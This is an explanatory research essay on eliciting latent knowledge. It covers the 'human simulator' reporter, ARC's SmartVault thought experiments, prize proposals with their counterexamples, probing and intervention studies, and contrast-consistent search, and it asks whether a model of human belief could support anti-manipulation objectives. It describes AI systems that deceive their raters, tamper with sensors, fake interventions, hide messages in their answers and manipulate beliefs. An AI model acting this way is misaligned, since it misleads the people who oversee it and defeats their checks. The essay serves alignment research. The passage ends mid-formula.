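# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge as a variable for blocking manipulation

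## Why a model's picture of human belief matters in two ways

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A second line of work looks for training goals under which an AI gains nothing by changing what people believe or want. Both depend on the difference between how things are and how a person believes them to be.

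Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave a language model a story about Noor, a barista. Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, then turns to another job. A coworker who missed the order swaps in almond milk, and Noor doesn't notice. Along with the story, the model was given a claim about what the pitcher holds. The claim that it holds oat milk is false, but Noor believes it. Zhu and colleagues could read from the model's internal state both whether the claim was true and whether Noor believed it.

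Now suppose the café has an AI system that watches the counter through a camera, and Noor rates the system after each shift. Noor asks it what is in the pitcher. ELK researchers want it to answer "almond milk", but fear it will say "oat milk", which is what Noor would have concluded from a glance at the counter. The fear is reasonable because the system would most likely be trained on Noor's own corrections. Answering truthfully and answering as Noor would give the same result whenever Noor is right, but when Noor is wrong, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a system that copies the mistake fits the data better. They call this kind of system a human simulator, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still draws the distinction in the same words.

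The rating creates a different problem. Noor rates the shift as she believes it went, so the system can score well by leaving her unaware of the milk. Rewarding the system for giving Noor the "right" beliefs would require somebody to specify which beliefs are right, which is already a problem for milk and a much bigger one for politics. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing the incentive to influence such beliefs. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen variable, which in the café would be Noor's belief about the milk. A goal built to block manipulation therefore needs a representation of what the human believes, which is what ELK researchers hope not to get as an answer.

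### World models, probes and interventions

An AI's *world model* is the part of it that represents how things are and predicts what follows from actions. Engineers sometimes build one as a separate module, so they know where it is. In a large neural network trained as a single piece, researchers have to search for it. Such a network turns an input into an output by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, from layer to layer. Whatever picture the network has of Noor or the milk must be somewhere in these activations.

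Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer a criterion for having found one. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let W be the real living room, α the camera that turns the room into input data, and f₁ the first part of the network, which turns that input into activations. Let φ be the map from the real room to a simple floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers the same floor plan from them:

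g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

The function g has to be simple, since a complicated one could work out the floor plan by itself, even if the network didn't represent it. And if an equally simple function could recover the plan from the raw camera data, the network hasn't learned anything by containing it. Li and colleagues require only a picture of the current state, and leave the effects of actions to later work. This is a weaker requirement than the definition this discussion began with, and it omits the part that matters for manipulation, which depends on what an action would lead somebody to believe.

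In practice g is usually a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read one property off the activations. A typical probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights fitted on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To build one for Noor's belief, a researcher runs many stories through the network, labels each claim according to whether the character would accept it, fits the weights, and then tries the probe on stories it has not met. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, are strict about what success means. High accuracy shows that the information is present. It may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream making any use of it. A powerful enough probe can even manufacture a result, so a common check trains a second probe on randomly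 assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the first.

In a *causal graph*, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the café, the coworker's swap has an arrow to the contents of the pitcher. The swap and Noor's line of sight both have arrows to Noor's belief, which has arrows to what Noor serves and how Noor rates the shift. A causal influence diagram adds nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score the agent is trying to raise. Farquhar and colleagues use this notation, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate ELK in it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. Friedl and colleagues call a variable "latent" for someone who has to decide without observing it directly. The milk is latent for Noor, and Noor's belief is latent for the people who design the system, which is a large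 part of why the second line of work is hard. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing beliefs among the limits of their method.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on it. The notation do(X = x) means that the constant x replaces the rule that normally determines X, while the causes of X stay the same. This differs from learning that X equals x. If the café system learns that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk, it should treat it as more likely that Noor saw the swap. If it computes do(belief = almond), it should not draw that conclusion, because the intervention set the belief in place of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human action, so a person doesn't have to set the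 variable.

Researchers can similarly intervene on a network's activations. Li and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Radford's team could read the neuron to find the mood of a text, and could also set it to control what the network wrote. When they fixed its value at one, the network produced favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at zero, it produced unfavourable ones.

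Causal abstraction, which Barez and colleagues also cover, connects the two sorts of intervention. A high-level description such as "these activations hold Noor's belief" is correct if changing the belief in the causal graph and changing the activations in the network lead to matching results. Successfully reading the belief from the activations isn't enough to establish that.

### Reading a variable and writing to it

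A probe that reads a variable accurately can still be very poor at changing it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The variable was the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, so they could calculate exactly what the network should output for any value of it. They fitted one probe by ordinary regression and another by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The ordinary probe read the variable more accurately, with a mean squared error about forty times lower than the ridge probe's (0.00009 against 0.004). But when they used the probes to change the variable to new values, the network's output missed the correct one by 0.214 with the ordinary probe and by only 0.002 with the ridge probe.

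Their explanation is short. Along any one of the activations' principal directions (the uncorrelated axes along which they vary), regression assigns the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is how much the activations vary along it, λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight as soon as it has a trace of correlation with the target, whether or not the network uses it. The probe reads well and points at nothing that matters. The same thing happened in Llama-2-7B, a full-sized language model, with people's years of birth: editing along the ordinary probe's direction did no better than leaving the network alone, while the penalised probe roughly halved the error. Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that the output shifts as the truth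 predicts, and this seems the right standard for a belief variable too.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result, from a language model navigating a grid drawn in text. From the activations over the last few words of the model's reasoning, the researchers could predict quite well how settled its choice of move was. But when they edited those activations to produce a particular move, they succeeded only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as random edits of the same size. Adding one sentence to the written reasoning, stating that the second-favourite move was correct, switched the choice every time when the model was less than 70% committed. The comparison between predicting and editing is imperfect, because they predicted how *settled* the choice was but tried to change *which* move the model chose. Okcu and colleagues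 conclude only that the edits they tried give little control, not that the network ignores the information. Still, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result using another method. It splits activations into many separate features and ranks them twice, by how much a probe relies on them and by how much the model's answer does. Many of the features the probe relied on mattered little to the answer, though some mattered to both.

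### Five questions to put to any case

Suppose someone claims that a system contains a representation of what a person believes. Whether that representation could serve either purpose depends on five questions:

1. Whose belief does it stand for, and at what time?
2. Does the system store it, or compute it when a task calls for it?
3. Can a probe read it?
4. Can an intervention change it, with the right consequences?
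5. Does it respond to the agent's own planned actions?

"What the human believes" depends on which person is meant, when, and what evidence they have seen. Noor before the swap, Noor after tasting the milk, the customer, and a typical person shown the camera footage may all hold different beliefs. ELK's human simulator answers as the people who labelled the training data would after seeing certain evidence. An objective meant to protect Noor has to track her own beliefs during and after the shift, including her beliefs about things the camera never showed.

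The second question is where and when to look. A network might represent Noor's belief from the moment she turns away, or it might store only the facts of the story and compute the belief when asked about Noor. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes similar possibilities for networks that can answer as different characters. Each character's knowledge might be readable in every context, or only when that character is present. If the network computes the belief only when asked, a probe applied at any other time will not detect it, and the belief will not be available to an objective that needs it while the network is choosing what to do.

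A probe meant to read Noor's belief also needs training stories in which that belief is false. Whenever Noor sees the swap, her belief matches the truth, so a probe trained only on those stories could be tracking either one. ELK has the same problem in reverse, because a researcher who wants the truth can end up with a probe that tracks what a person believes.

Changing the belief variable should have fairly specific consequences. If Noor's belief is set to "almond milk", the world model should predict that she pours the milk away or warns the customer, but it should not predict any change in the pitcher. An edit that alters the predicted contents of the pitcher has changed the wrong variable. If an edit alters the answer to "what does Noor think?" but not her predicted behaviour, it has probably changed a representation used for talking about Noor rather than the one used for predicting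 her.

The last question is the most demanding. To tell whether a plan works by changing Noor's mind, the system must represent what she would believe if it told her about the swap, if it kept quiet, and if it pointed the camera at the wall. A model of only what Noor believes now might pass every other test but would be useless here. So would a record of typical human opinion, because it doesn't change with what the system does to Noor.

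One hypothesis is that the human simulator, a failure case in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is also the variable that a manipulation-blocking objective needs. If so, ELK has already described the part that work on blocking manipulation is missing, though the two literatures grew up largely apart. A human simulator is a procedure for answering questions, whereas a *human-belief variable* is a quantity in a world model that stands for what a particular person believes at a particular time. The hypothesis is therefore that the procedure computes this quantity, or that one part of the network serves as both. A network could contain a human simulator good enough to worry ELK researchers but nothing that an objective against manipulation could use.

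## The SmartVault and ARC's human simulator

Christiano and colleagues define the human simulator using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera that films the room and many actuators (parts that a controller can move) for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to use the actuators against a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them.

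The SmartVault's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast would be rated highest. Many action sequences are far too complicated for the raters to follow, so they judge by the video. A plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal can be rated as highly as one that keeps the thief out. More cameras might help for a while, but the same search would then look for actions that would fool those too. Christiano and colleagues count a person who checks on the vault as one more sensor, and worry about a system that incapacitates that person and writes their report itself.

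When the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture because somebody will tamper with the camera, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. The reporter is an extra part of the network that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

### Two reporters

Nobody can say in advance how a large network would reason, so Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes are variables connected by arrows. Each node has a rule that gives the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the planned actions, computes probabilities for the rest, and reads off its forecast of the second part.

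The people who label the reporter's training data have their own Bayes net, whose nodes differ from the predictor's. Their net might include a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what occupies each point in space. A labeller sees both parts of the video and the list of actions, infers the most likely state of everything else, and answers the question from the relevant nodes.

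After the predictor finishes its inference, the direct translator computes each node in the human net as some function of the predictor's nodes. To locate the diamond, it finds the points in space that the diamond occupies and checks which human categories they fall under. The human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part from the predictor. It runs the labeller's inference on those and answers from the result. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

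Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters out as short programs for a toy universe, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor keeps track of individual cells. The humans of this universe see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. When somebody asks whether an object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator computes

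P(yes) = Σₛ p(s) · T(s)

and the human simulator computes

P(yes) = Σₛ p(s) · Σₜ h(t | o(s)) · Y(t)

Here s is a complete history of the cells, and p(s) is the probability that the predictor gives it. T(s) is 1 if the right pattern of cells is in the right place, and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, o(s) is what a human would observe in that history, t is a history described in terms of objects, h(t | o(s)) is the probability a human would give t after those observations, and Y(t) is 1 if t has the object in the right place. The cells affect the simulator's answer only through o(s), so if two histories look the same to a human, the simulator gives the same answer for both.

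### Why the labels cannot separate them

Labellers can only give answers they are confident in, so the training data come from easy cases. For instance, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera only in ways that any labeller would spot. The labeller's belief is then correct, so both reporters have the same loss, the error score that training reduces.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know whether gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, would find the direct translator or the human simulator. In the Game of Life, the simulator is both shorter and faster when the objects are large enough. The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells for every object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so it grows more slowly.

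Mistaken labels would make the simulator score better than an honest reporter, as Noor's mistakes would in the café. Training on a billion labels without a mistake requires an error rate of about one in a billion, while training on ten thousand requires only a rate well below one in ten thousand. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a human is sure that some alternative is better, training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might have gone wrong, and rechecking the few labels that affect the reporter most. They treat this as the easier half of the problem, because the simulator would score as well as an honest reporter even if every label were correct.

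Someone who wanted a model of human belief would instead keep the labellers' mistakes and collect more of them. When a labeller marks a video of a fake diamond "safe", the label is wrong about the diamond but accurately records what the labeller believes. Training on such labels would favour the human simulator over the direct translator. It should therefore be fairly easy to train a human simulator on purpose, which nobody can yet say of the direct translator. Whether a manipulation-blocking objective could use anything in the result depends on where the belief is and whose it is.

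### Where the belief is

In the simulator's formula, a human appears only in h, which is part of the reporter. The predictor supplies the histories and their probabilities, neither of which has to involve anyone's beliefs. A predictor that represented only cells could still have an excellent human simulator attached, and a researcher who searched that predictor for a human-belief variable wouldn't find one.

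In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider whether the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people instead of learning its own. The predictor already needs a good model of how people behave to forecast a world with people in it. They think reuse "seems almost inevitable" if the predictor and reporter train together. They still set the case aside, because a method that stopped the reporter from borrowing a model of people wouldn't stop it from building one. This makes sense for ELK, which aims to rule out every kind of simulator. But the borrowed model is the more useful case for the question of manipulation, because only a borrowed model would put the belief inside the predictor as well.

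This affects what an intervention can do. The reporter branches off from the predictor, and nothing in the predictor depends on the reporter's answers. If a researcher overwrote the belief inside a self-contained simulator, the answer about the diamond would change but the forecast video would not. If the new belief were that the diamond had gone, the owner should raise the alarm, but nobody in the video would. If the reporter instead used the predictor's own model of people, overwriting the belief there might also change the owner's predicted behaviour.

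Christiano and colleagues come closest to describing a stored belief when they discuss interpretability. They note that a researcher looking for a neuron that tracks the diamond might instead find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. They suggest ruling this out by looking at how the neuron relates to others. Someone looking for the human's belief could use the same check to confirm that they had found it.

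### Whose belief it is

The simulator models a labeller who watches the whole video. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after the thief has left. If asked whether the diamond was in the room just after the theft, the simulator answers no, because the labeller has seen the rip. A manipulation-blocking objective needs the belief of an owner watching live, who would have thought the diamond was there.

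Christiano and colleagues assume that all the humans share one Bayes net, an informal combination of what each of them understands, so the labeller isn't a particular person. This net grows during the argument. In an early proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of three others will miss it, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter could make the best inference possible from everything humans understand, in effect checking all hundred flaws, and it would match the operator's labels. If AI assistants teach the labellers new science, a reporter can simulate people who have learned it. Christiano and colleagues still call such a reporter a human simulator "for ease".

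ARC held a contest for ELK proposals in early 2022. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, includes in the human's net everything that people would understand after all the AI help the budget allows. ARC's *ELK prize results* extends this to the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps humans train another, and so on. The human being simulated then has little in common with the owner of the diamond. A system could talk the owner into a false belief without changing what a labeller with this much AI help would conclude from the footage. If an objective protected only the labeller's belief, the system could still benefit from misleading the owner.

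Some contest entries suggest how a simulator might represent particular people. They would train a reporter on a series of labellers, each more careful than the last, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. In one version, every label carries a tag for the labeller who produced it. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter would learn to model each labeller by tag, and would behave badly when given a tag that no real labelling process could have produced. This is a failure for ELK, but a simulator that takes the person as an input is much closer to a human-belief variable. The tag could represent the owner and the evidence the owner has seen.

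The human simulator also has difficulty with questions about the owner's mind. If somebody asks it whether the owner believes the diamond is safe, it gives the labeller's opinion of what the owner believes. That opinion may well be wrong if the system has deceived the owner off camera, whereas the direct translator would answer correctly. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the ELK problem as how to answer questions about variables that nobody observes directly. The owner's belief, like Noor's, is such a variable, so reading it off a predictor may require solving ELK. This could be easier than the usual case, because owners can say what they believe, whereas nobody can label an undetectable theft.

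Christiano and colleagues' own ideas about manipulation also rely on honest answers. They don't expect ELK to flag subtle manipulation, and they don't use the human simulator against it. They imagine a viewer who sees a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to spend their time making paperclips. The viewer can review their own reasoning and find nothing wrong. But beforehand the viewer had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others, and almost all possible versions of the viewer who saw a different one would think the paperclips a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues propose presuming in favour of the conclusion the viewer reaches in most of these worlds. The AI would therefore have to report truthfully what the same person would come to think after many different events, and they aren't sure it could do so even if somebody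 solved ELK.

They would also separate the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it, so that an AI can't raise the score by making the inhabitants easier to please. They describe this as a special case of a 2018 proposal by Everitt, who later co-wrote the paper on path-specific objectives. The two lines of work are therefore connected here, though not through the human simulator.

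### Telling them apart by how they compute

Since both reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for a *regulariser* that would favour the direct translator. They use the term for an extra penalty that depends on both the reporter's answers and how it computes them. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, and the Alignment Research Center notes that such cases "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that real networks behave this way.

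The first idea is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while the direct translator only has to represent how each human concept appears in the predictor. The breaker replies that the human model has a fixed size, but the translation can become more complicated without limit as the predictor grows. If the predictor works with physical fields, the translator must get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to people in a room. The breaker has a similar reply to penalising computation time, although Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this idea because the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. Someone looking for a simulator inside a network therefore couldn't rely on its size or speed to recognise it.

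Another regulariser uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the forecast video last, and the simulator needs that video, whereas the direct translator needs only the earlier computation of where the diamond is. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for all the computation that produced the activations it reads, and for its own computation as well. Without the second penalty, the reporter could read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work itself. In the case of the ripped screen, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond will be stolen, while the simulator also needs the later computation of whether the screen will rip.

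In the counterexample, a more careful thief first tampers with the camera, so well that no human will ever detect it, and will take the diamond only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. Once the tampering has happened, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, and the penalty favors it.

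So a researcher can't assume that truth comes early in the computation and belief comes late. The order of computation also doesn't have to match the order of cause and effect, as Abram Demski, who won a prize in the contest, explains in *ELK Thought Dump*. A program's steps correspond to the events it models when it runs a causal model forwards, but not when it uses the same model to reason back from evidence to causes. Changing an early step may therefore not amount to changing an early event, so anyone who wants to intervene on a belief has to know what the step they are changing represents.

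Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the vault's planned actions include repeatedly reading one location in memory. The predictor models how this can corrupt the camera, and assigns a 49% chance to successful tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief. The labeller would assign 1% to each. About half of the predicted videos show a diamond on the pedestal. The simulated labeller must explain each of these videos by tampering or by a successful defence, considers the two equally likely, and hardly ever needs both. The human simulator's answers therefore average about 25% for each, and it almost never reports both together. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering and 1% for a successful defence, and treats the two as independent.

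This odd negative correlation comes from doing human inference on somebody else's forecasts, so it could help a researcher recognise a simulator. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that checks its own answers for such patterns and corrects them. Training would favour that reporter only if the training penalised the pattern. A researcher who wants to find the simulator and keep it doesn't need to penalise the pattern, and might learn more from the same test.

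### The prize entries

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, an entry had to survive every counterexample then on ARC's list, so ARC needed new counterexamples to defeat the winners.

The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so several entries would reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC replies that a simulator could treat that state as a random number and use it to choose among the stories that a human would find believable. Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. In a series of thefts, for example, the fake screen might go up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, yet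 the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objects that the predictor's own representation might change just as abruptly. If it stored facts as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely alter a sentence but would greatly change the world it described. A sudden jump in the answers would then be weak evidence of whether the reporter was tracking the predictor's beliefs.

The most popular prize-winning idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI. In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar have the predictor rely on the reporter's output to make its forecasts. A human simulator would discard more of what the predictor has worked out, so the forecasts should get worse. But the reporter might hide the missing information in the phrasing of its answers or, if ARC prevented that, in details that the evidence leaves open, such as what is happening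 on the dark side of the moon. An answer that looked like a human belief could then also contain a hidden message, and an objective that held the answer fixed would hold the message fixed too.

### Looking for a model of the human

A human simulator has to do much of the reasoning that a human would do, so some entrants proposed to recognise it by how useful it is for predicting people. They might train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, measure how much they would have to alter the reporter to make it a good predictor of people, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a model already known to predict them. These methods can work only if predicting people differs from answering well. To separate the two, the Alignment Research Center suggests using questions about which the human is unsure, or the human's own estimates of that uncertainty.

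The counterexample matters because someone who wanted a human-belief variable would do something close to this. For any reporter, there is a scrambled version that gives the same answers but is useless for any other task. Cryptographers think indistinguishability obfuscation can plausibly scramble programs this thoroughly, and ARC thinks much cruder scrambling would defeat the entries. If the simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, a scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the translator, and it would pass the test.

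The network may therefore contain a model of the human even if researchers fail to find one. A researcher could still run a scrambled simulator and record its answers, which is enough for some purposes, but the simulator would contain no recognisable belief to set to a new value. Scrambling is less of a threat to someone who wants to keep the simulator, because it is an advantage only when training penalises a visible model of people. The threat would return if the agent could score better by keeping its manipulation out of the variable that the objective protects.

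An entry that earned an honourable mention aimed to make the reporter "mind-blind". It proposed deliberately training a separate model, a human simulator, to answer questions about what a human believes. A detector would then try to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's, and training would penalise the reporter whenever the detector succeeded. The hope was that, although a reporter could easily keep its knowledge out of its answers, it would be hard for it to simulate a human without the simulation being detected.

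The aim here is the reverse of what a manipulation-blocking objective requires. An agent that can't represent a person's belief can still change it by accident, and nobody can tell the agent to disregard the benefits of changing a variable it doesn't have. But the proposal would produce a useful by-product, since the separate simulator is trained to model human belief and a researcher would know exactly where to find it.

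Removing the information may also be difficult. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer showed what a human would believe. ARC points out that the most efficient compressor might itself contain a human simulator. The compressor would use it to work out which worlds a human would consider likely, then encode only the differences that matter to a human. ARC isn't sure that this is computationally feasible.

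### Setting an answer and watching what follows

Demski's prize-winning proposal tests a reporter by intervention. The Alignment Research Center describes the steps as follows:

1. Take a situation from the data and let a human question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a different answer to one question. For example, suppose that the diamond had gone.
3. Make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give this answer.
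4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what has changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions, and have the human judge whether the answers fit together.

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski adds that the reporter must answer each question separately, and that nobody tells it which change the human requested. If the human has asked for a stolen diamond and an unchanged video, a simple simulator will answer from the video that the diamond is safe. The human knows that it was stolen, however complicated the situation is, because the human specified the situation.

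The simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, so the direct way to intervene on its answer is to change the forecast video. Setting the answer to "stolen" would then make the video show an empty pedestal. This changes the labeller's evidence, and their belief changes only as a result. A manipulation-blocking objective needs to separate belief from evidence, because it has to evaluate what would happen if the owner's belief stayed the same while the evidence changed.

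ARC gives two counterexamples. In the first, the reporter is *non-local*, meaning that no fixed part of the predictor determines the answer to a given question. The predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language and store each claim in a place that depends on which facts it processed first, so there would be no standard place to make the change. The owner's belief could also be stored in different places in different situations. A researcher might then have to search for it again in each new situation, and an objective that protected a fixed set of activations would often protect the wrong thing.

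In the second counterexample, a fake intervention, the reporter always checks one spot in the predictor, which ARC calls the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the labeller as usual. If someone has altered it, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded note, such as "suppose that the diamond has gone", and simulates a human answering questions about that supposition. Writing the note takes a smaller change than altering everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so step 3 will select it. The simulated human then keeps the answers perfectly consistent. Demski had already found a version of this problem and noticed that such a reporter would look suspicious because it always reads from the same place. He left open whether that could repair the proposal.

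The fake intervention is the most instructive of ARC's counterexamples for anyone who wants to hold a belief fixed. A researcher could edit some activations, see every answer about the owner's belief change as intended, and conclude that the edit had changed the belief, when it might have changed only a signal to the part of the network that answers questions. In that case the owner's predicted behaviour would stay the same, because training only on real footage would not have taught the predictor to use that signal.

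### A reporter that reasons alone

ARC's description leaves some doubt about whether the human simulator represents a human at all. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem is a reporter that does its own reasoning instead of reading the answer from the predictor, and that many readers mistake this for a reporter that wants to look good to people. The human simulator works out where the diamond is from the video, much as a human would, and goes wrong where a human would. It is only one example of such a reporter, and others might reason less like humans do.

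If this is right, the simulator's conclusion that the diamond is safe is about the diamond itself. It matches the labeller's belief because both come from similar reasoning, but nothing in the network marks it as a person's belief. The network therefore probably wouldn't use it to predict what the owner will do next. Changing it would be no more likely to alter the owner's predicted actions than changing a second observer's mind would be to alter what the owner does.

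Human error can help distinguish the two kinds of reporter. A reporter that merely reasons in a human way has no reason to copy a labeller's lapses of attention or personal prejudices, but one that models the labeller does. According to the post, the more human biases appear in the training data, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict what humans think. Mistaken labels would therefore favour the simulator over the direct translator, and particularly a simulator that models the labeller.

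*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also mentions, but leaves aside, the possibility that the predictor might already hold "what humans think" somewhere in its state, in a form that is easier to translate than the truth. A reporter could then read its answers from this stored belief without doing any human reasoning itself. This case would suit a manipulation-blocking objective best. Collin Burns and colleagues raised a similar possibility for language models, which might contain a feature for what a human would say.

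## Contrast-consistent search and Alice's opinion

A reporter trained on people's labels can learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by reading the truth from a language model's activations without labels. They relied on truth following logical rules. For example, if "the pitcher holds almond milk" is true, then "the pitcher does not hold almond milk" is false. They expected few other features of a language model to follow the same rules, so they searched the activations for one that did, a method they named *contrast-consistent search*.

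Noor's beliefs mostly follow these rules too. She believes that the pitcher holds oat milk, so she rejects the claim that it doesn't. The method might therefore find a person's belief instead of the truth. This would be a failure for ELK but also an easy way to locate a human-belief variable. In an experiment with a character called Alice, the method seemed to find her belief instead of the truth.

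### From a question to a score

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, and nobody needs to know the answers. The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a *contrast pair* such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers then run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.

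The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe could easily pick up on that. To remove it, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" text, x⁻ is the "No" text, φ gives the activations, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. This step, called normalisation, should preserve the difference between true and false, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

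A linear probe then turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to lower the loss

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the pairs. The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

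Suppose the question is whether Noor's pitcher holds almond milk, and the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. To get a single answer, the researchers average p⁺ with 1 − p⁻. This gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. Other outputs for the same question would score as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
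|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | almond milk |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | not almond milk |

The last row is the answer Noor would give, and it has the same loss as the true answer. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". When they measured accuracy, they used whichever reading scored higher.

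The researchers tested the method on six language models and ten datasets. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and probes trained with labels gave 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall, so the probe was doing more than repeating the model's answers.

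### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. (Sebastian Farquhar is also the first author of the paper on path-specific objectives.) Their first theorem concerns any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be 1 when the true answer is yes, when Noor would say yes, or when the question has an even number of letters. Take the probe that outputs

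p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

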